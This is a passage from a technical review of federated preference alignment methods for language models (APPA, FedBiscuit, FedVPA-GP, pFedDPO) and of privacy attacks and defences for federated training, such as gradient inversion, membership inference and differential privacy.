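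Differences appear in the ranking task, where the FI started below 0.9. When the policy trained on the Borda score, a reward that gives more credit for placing the top options correctly, the adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61, compared with 0.58 for averaging. But in their discussion, Srewa and colleagues describe 0.61 as the score of the worst-served group. In their results table, that group scores 0.45, lower than the 0.47 it gets under averaging. They seem to have made the same mistake for another reward, quoting 0.53 where the table has 0.42. The results therefore don't support their claim that the adaptive rule does most for the worst-served group.

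### APPA

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) raises the threshold for switching to a plain average from 0.9 to 0.99, which keeps the adaptive weights in use longer. It tests three small language models on the Pew data and on OpinionQA, a set of US surveys in which the groups are demographic, such as Protestants or people from the South. It reports that its method improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging.

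The 28% comes from the ranking task. The table below gives the Borda score of the worst-served group in that task. "Fine-tuned" refers to a model trained on the most common answer across all groups. This model was also the starting point for PPO.

| Data and model | Original model | Fine-tuned | PPO, average | PPO, minimum | PPO, APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | **0.461** |
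| Pew, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | **0.487** |
| Pew, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | **0.429** |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | **0.318** | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 | **0.294** | 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | **0.239** | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

For Gemma on the Pew data, APPA scored 0.461, which is 28% above the 0.359 under averaging but only 6% above the original model's 0.434 before any training. On OpinionQA, APPA beat averaging for all three models but was never the best option for the worst-served group.

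APPA did better when the models had to predict distributions. On the Pew data, it had the highest average and worst-group scores for all three models. Compared with averaging, it raised the worst-group score by about 4% for Gemma and Llama and 15% for Qwen. On OpinionQA, it led for Gemma and Llama, but the minimum rule gave Qwen a higher average score (0.823) than APPA did (0.780).

Srewa and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so small differences, such as 0.315 against 0.312, mean little. In the Pew distribution task, the minimum rule's FI is higher than averaging's by 0.0300 to 0.0302 in eight of nine comparisons, which cover three models and three measures. Separate training runs would rarely produce such a constant gap, and the researchers don't explain it.

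The scores also depend on PluralLLM. Not every country answered every question, so Srewa and colleagues used PluralLLM's predictions as the target in both training and testing. If those predictions are wrong for a country, a policy that reproduces the error gets a high score.

### The limit of one shared answer

Both studies use prompts about a "typical group" without specifying which group, so the policy has to give every country the same answer.

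Suppose 90% of one group answers yes to a question and 90% of another answers no. APPA's main score for the Pew data is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured here in bits. The shared policy gets its highest average score by predicting an even split, which scores 0.85 for each group. Predicting 90% yes would score 1.00 for the first group and 0.47 for the second, a mean of 0.73. The even split would be best under the average, minimum and adaptive rules, while matching one group would be best only under the maximum rule.

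Because the two groups have equal scores, the FI is a perfect 1, even though the prediction describes neither group. The alignment score of 0.85 doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is about what APPA achieved on average for Gemma and Llama. Better aggregation can't fix this, because the policy, unlike PluralLLM's predictor, receives no information about which group it is answering for.

### Several reward models

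*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedBiscuit, an alternative to using a single reward model. FedBiscuit groups clients with similar preferences, and the clients train several binary selectors, which are language models that pick the better of two answers.

More selectors did not always help. In the paper's 2024 version, moving from one selector to three raised the win rate of a Gemma-2B policy from 77.3% to 83.8% when the selectors were also based on Gemma-2B. With selectors based on the smaller Qwen-2 0.5B, the win rate fell from 86.7% to 78.5%. A LLaMA-2-7B policy showed the same pattern. FedBiscuit is designed to capture the preferences clients share, so it doesn't give conflicting groups different answers.

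### Conditioning on the user

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedVPA-GP, a method that gives the model information about each client. An encoder summarises a client's past choices as a short list of numbers, $z$. The selector uses $z$ to judge answers as that client would. The server then trains a policy that also receives $z$, so the same prompt can produce different answers for different clients.

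The main difficulty is that each client has little data. Training normally pulls $z$ towards a standard distribution, and with few examples this pull can make $z$ nearly the same for everyone. FedVPA-GP replaces the standard distribution with a mixture of other clients' distributions, and each client learns how much weight to give each of the others. The server also sorts clients into clusters, and training pulls each client's $z$ towards a reference point for its cluster.

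Koo and colleagues tested this on a dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers. Half the clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers against those of a fixed baseline model. These are the win rates for Gemma-2B:

| Method | Helpfulness, 10 clients | Harmlessness, 10 clients | Helpfulness, 100 clients | Harmlessness, 100 clients |
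|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 52% | 82% | 43% | 76% |
| $z$ without the two additions | 67% | 89% | 53% | 80% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73% | 96% | 60% | 92% |

Most of the gain in helpfulness over FedBiscuit came from using $z$ at all. The two additions mattered more for new clients. In a separate test, FedVPA-GP's helpfulness win rate was 65% for clients that had taken part in training and 63% for those that hadn't. Without the additions, the rates were 56% and 49%.

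FedVPA-GP also performed well when one type of client was rare. When only 20% of clients cared about helpfulness, it won 65% of helpfulness comparisons, while FedBiscuit won 44%. This is better evidence that minorities are protected than a high FI, because it measures how well the model does what the smaller group wants.

Still, the test had only two types of client, and Koo and colleagues set the number of clusters to two to match. Real users would not fall so neatly into types, and a developer would not know in advance how many clusters to use.

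### Private adapters

*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) presents pFedDPO, which extends federated DPO by giving each client a small private adapter alongside its copy of the shared model. The adapter changes how the model's attention layers behave. For a weight matrix with 589,824 parameters, the default adapter has 12,288. Clients train both parts but send the server only their changes to the shared model. The adapter carries over between rounds, giving each client a lasting personal component that FedRLHF's published algorithm lacks.

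In theory, the adapters can absorb some of the disagreement between clients, so that the clients' updates to the shared model conflict less. Jiang and Sarkar show that this improves the convergence bound if the reduction in conflict outweighs the error from adapters that haven't finished training.

The experiments don't show a clear benefit to users from pFedDPO. With five clients and an 82-million-parameter model, it correctly predicted about 80% of preferences between Reddit comments, while ordinary federated DPO predicted 82%. On the chatbot data that Koo and colleagues also used, one figure shows pFedDPO at about 95% and ordinary federated DPO at about 92%, but another shows pFedDPO averaging only 90–92% across clients.

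Jiang and Sarkar measured accuracy on the same pairs they had used for training, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. They also divided the pairs among clients at random, so the clients' preferences differed only by chance, and the experiments could not test whether private adapters help people who really disagree.

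## Attack tests and formal guarantees: how private the training is

Srewa and colleagues describe PluralLLM as privacy-preserving, and Fan and colleagues claim "robust privacy preservation" for FedRLHF. Both claims rest on raw data staying with the clients. Neither team tested its system with attacks or proved a limit on what an outsider could learn. Srewa and colleagues mention that adversaries can use shared parameters to infer sensitive information. Fan and colleagues note that applications needing formal guarantees could add differential privacy, which they leave to future work.

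### The case for keeping data local

Keeping raw data local still has benefits. A breach can't expose conversations that the server never received, and an institution that isn't allowed to share its records can still take part in training. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* that a doctor's rating of a diagnostic answer may contain a patient's health information, and a lawyer's rating may reflect privileged advice. They argue that with local training, a rural hospital in Kenya could influence a shared model without giving up control of its data.

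Jiang and colleagues also make a legal argument. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts organisations to the data they need for a stated purpose and limits reuse for other purposes. In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA governs preference data from healthcare. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that compliance depends on details such as consent, de-identification and jurisdiction, but still call distributed training "architecturally compliant". That claim is too strong, because training on a clinic's records may be a new use of them wherever the computation happens. Their argument also assumes that clients protect their updates with differential privacy and secure aggregation, but PluralLLM and FedRLHF use neither.

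Updates could reveal training examples, whether someone took part, or what a client prefers. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that recover each of these, but mostly on image classifiers and simulated control tasks.

### Recovering training examples

In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker, often the server, tries to reconstruct data from the update that the data produced. The attacker starts with an invented example, calculates the update it would cause, and adjusts the example until its update matches the real one.

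In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on images. The version that needs no special access performed poorly. Better reconstructions required either extra resources, such as a trained image generator, or a server that tampers with the model it sends out, which clients can detect. Larger batches, higher resolution and several local training steps all made reconstruction harder. When clients trained only a small set of added parameters, as developers often do with large models, attackers recovered low-resolution images but failed on larger ones.

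This is fairly good news for PluralLLM and FedRLHF, whose clients make five or six passes over their data before sending anything. But all the countries in PluralLLM answer the same questions, so an attacker with the questionnaire would already know the inputs and only have to recover the percentages. In the experiments, the percentages weren't secret either, because Pew publishes its survey results.

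He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attacked systems closer to FedRLHF, in which three agents learned games or control tasks and shared their gradients. The attacker knew 0.3% of the training data and used it to rule out reconstructions that matched the gradient but broke the rules of the environment. He and Anle then added random noise to the gradients as a defence. These are the ranges across three simulated robot tasks:

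| Variance of the noise | Actions recovered | Return earned by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 79–84% | 90–109 |
| 0.001 | 63–71% | 68–90 |
| 0.01 | 10–14% | 35–43 |
| 0.1 | 2–10% | 20–35 |

No noise level both protected the actions and preserved a good policy. With noise of variance 0.001, the policies lost about a fifth of their return and the attacker still recovered about two-thirds of the actions.

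Batch size also mattered in the video game Pong, where reconstruction often failed when a gradient came from more than three examples. FedRLHF's review platforms each train on about 10,000 reviews and send the combined result of many steps, so recovering a particular review should be much harder.

FedRLHF's film recommender looks more exposed because each client is one person. Its model also stores a separate set of numbers for each film, and training normally changes only the numbers for films in the client's data. An update could therefore reveal which films the person rated, without any complex reconstruction.

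### Detecting who took part

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on language models trained centrally on human preferences. Their attack compares the probability the trained model assigns to an answer with the probability a reference model assigns to the same answer.

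Models trained with DPO leaked more than models trained with PPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to DPO training the policy directly on people's choices, without a reward model in between. Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments because it compares upper limits on the two methods' errors, and a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean a higher error.

On this evidence, FedRLHF's use of PPO for language models is safer than federated DPO. But the attacker in this study had access only to the finished model. A FedRLHF server has more information it could use in an attack, because it receives a separate update from every client in every round and knows which client sent it.

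Membership in the training data means something different when the client is a country, because PluralLLM trains on percentages rather than individual answers. If 1,000 people answered a question, one person can change a percentage by at most 0.1 points, which would be very hard to detect in the predictor. In a group of 10, one person could change it by 10 points.

The protection in the larger group comes from the pollster's averaging, not from federated learning, which starts only after the pollster has seen all 1,000 individual answers.

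### Inferring what a client prefers

A group may want to keep its overall opinions private even if no individual can be identified. *PPA* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a server can learn this kind of aggregate information about a client's data from image classifiers. The server measures how much further training on each category of image changes each client's model. A small change suggests that the client already had many examples of that category.

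The attack identified the most common category in a client's data 90% of the time for handwritten digits and 98% for small photographs of objects. In more realistic tests, it identified the type of item a shopper bought most often 78% of the time and the most common facial expression in a user's selfies 88% of the time.

The attack worked about equally well with up to 100 clients and up to 20 local passes over the data. Extra local training therefore seems to be a much weaker defence against this attack than against gradient inversion. This is probably because a client's dominant category influences every step in the same direction, while the details of single examples become hard to separate.

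"Preference" in this study means the most common category in the data, not a judgement about which answer is better. Still, PluralLLM's predictor may be an easier target than an image classifier, because its purpose is to estimate opinions. After local training, a country's copy should predict that country's answers better than the shared version does. The server could compare the two to see which answers had become more likely. Srewa and colleagues didn't test how much this comparison would reveal.

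### Secure aggregation and reweighting

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose group A's update changes a parameter by +1.0 and group B's changes it by −1.0. The groups agree on a random number, say 5.3, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 6.3 and −6.3, which still add up to zero. Real systems need more than two clients, because with only two, each could subtract its own change from the total to find the other's.

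Secure aggregation would block the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which requires access to individual models. It also works with both papers' averaging rules, because each client can multiply its update by a fixed weight before hiding it. According to Jiang and colleagues, however, researchers have not yet integrated secure aggregation with preference optimisation.

Reweighting groups according to how well the model serves them is harder, since the server normally needs each group's score to set the weights. In principle, the adaptive rule in the later study by Srewa and colleagues can avoid this. Each group could keep its own alignment history and calculate its own weight once it knew the total of $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$ across groups. The combined reward then requires only the sum of $e^{\alpha_g r_g}$. Even the test for switching to a plain average needs only sums, because

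$$\text{FI} = \frac{\big(\sum_g r_g\big)^2}{N \sum_g r_g^2}.$$

The server would then have to trust the groups' calculations, because nobody could check whether a group had exaggerated how badly the model served it.

Hiding updates also makes sabotage harder to stop. Common defences discard updates that differ sharply from the rest, but Jiang and colleagues point out that an honest group with unusual values can look just like an attacker. A server that can't see individual updates has no way to investigate the difference.

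### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a formal limit on leakage. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training method $M$ satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results $E$,

$$P(M(D) \in E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in E) + \delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The usual method caps each example's influence on the gradient, then adds random noise. The noise in He and Anle's experiment would provide a formal guarantee only with such a cap.

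Noise is a particular problem for preference training. The DPO gradient is the difference between a term for the preferred answer and a term for the rejected one, and Jiang and colleagues warn that noise can obscure this difference early in training. They conjecture that the number of comparisons each client needs grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ would require four times as many.

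In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) reduce the damage from noise by adding it only when they train the reward model. The language model then writes several answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. These later steps don't use the private data again, so the original guarantee still holds. The guarantee covers the whole record, including the prompt and both answers, whereas many earlier methods protect only the choice between the answers.

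Cho and Sun evaluated the method on 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, with 8,000 held back for testing. They froze Gemma-2B-it and trained a linear scorer on its internal vectors. The scorer picked the preferred answer 58.9% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Methods that added noise while training the policy scored 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing.

Cho and Sun used reward scores for their own method and answer probabilities for the others, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. They also don't report the scorer's accuracy without noise, so it's unclear how much accuracy is lost by adding it. Accuracy hardly changed with $\varepsilon$, and they suggest that the frozen model's vectors limited it more than the noise did.

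PluralLLM could borrow this design, since it also trains a small model on frozen vectors. But Cho and Sun trained on one central dataset and left federated training and multiple groups to future work. If each of $K$ equally large clients added its own noise, the noise in the average update would have $K$ times the variance that a trusted central party would need. Clients could avoid this by each adding less noise and using secure aggregation.

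The choice of what to protect matters as much as $\varepsilon$. Cho and Sun protect one comparison at a time. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, ignoring $\delta$, one comparison can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 1.6, but ten comparisons from the same person could together change it by a factor of up to about 148.

To protect citizens in PluralLLM, the pollster would have to add noise to the percentages before training. With 1,000 respondents, 100 questions, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points to each percentage. With 10,000 respondents, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

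Protecting a whole country's opinions would degrade the model much more, because the model would have to come out nearly the same whether or not that country took part. With only a handful of countries, it could then learn very little from any of them. Strong privacy for a few large groups therefore conflicts with the aim of representing them.

### Sending scores instead of parameters

Clients can also keep their models and send the server only scores for proposed answers. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this for models that answer questions about images. Each client trains its own reward model. For each answer, a small router model chooses the most suitable client, which returns one score.

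Lu and colleagues attacked the system as a malicious server, trying to detect training records from the scores. They measured success as the probability that the attack ranks a real training record above one that the client never used. The results ranged from 48.7% to 51.4%, where 50% is guessing. They also report that the attack found 22.1% of training records at a false alarm rate of 5%, which would be alarming, but only 8.4% at a rate of 10%. The 22.1% is probably a misprint, because allowing more false alarms can't lower the share of records found.

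The clients still send some parameters because they train the router together using FedAvg. Lu and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from these updates and failed. Their best attempt scored 0.03 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The results are encouraging, but they come from one simple membership attack and one reconstruction attack, and stronger methods might do better.

Lu and colleagues didn't test the most obvious risk, which is that the scores reveal what a client prefers. This could happen in the federated RLHF system of Srewa and colleagues, where each country scores how well the policy predicts its answers. Suppose the policy predicts that everyone will answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and the score is one minus the Wasserstein distance. The score then equals the country's share of yes answers, so a score of 0.3 reveals to the server that the share is 30%. After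 enough questions, the server could reconstruct most of the country's private table of answers.
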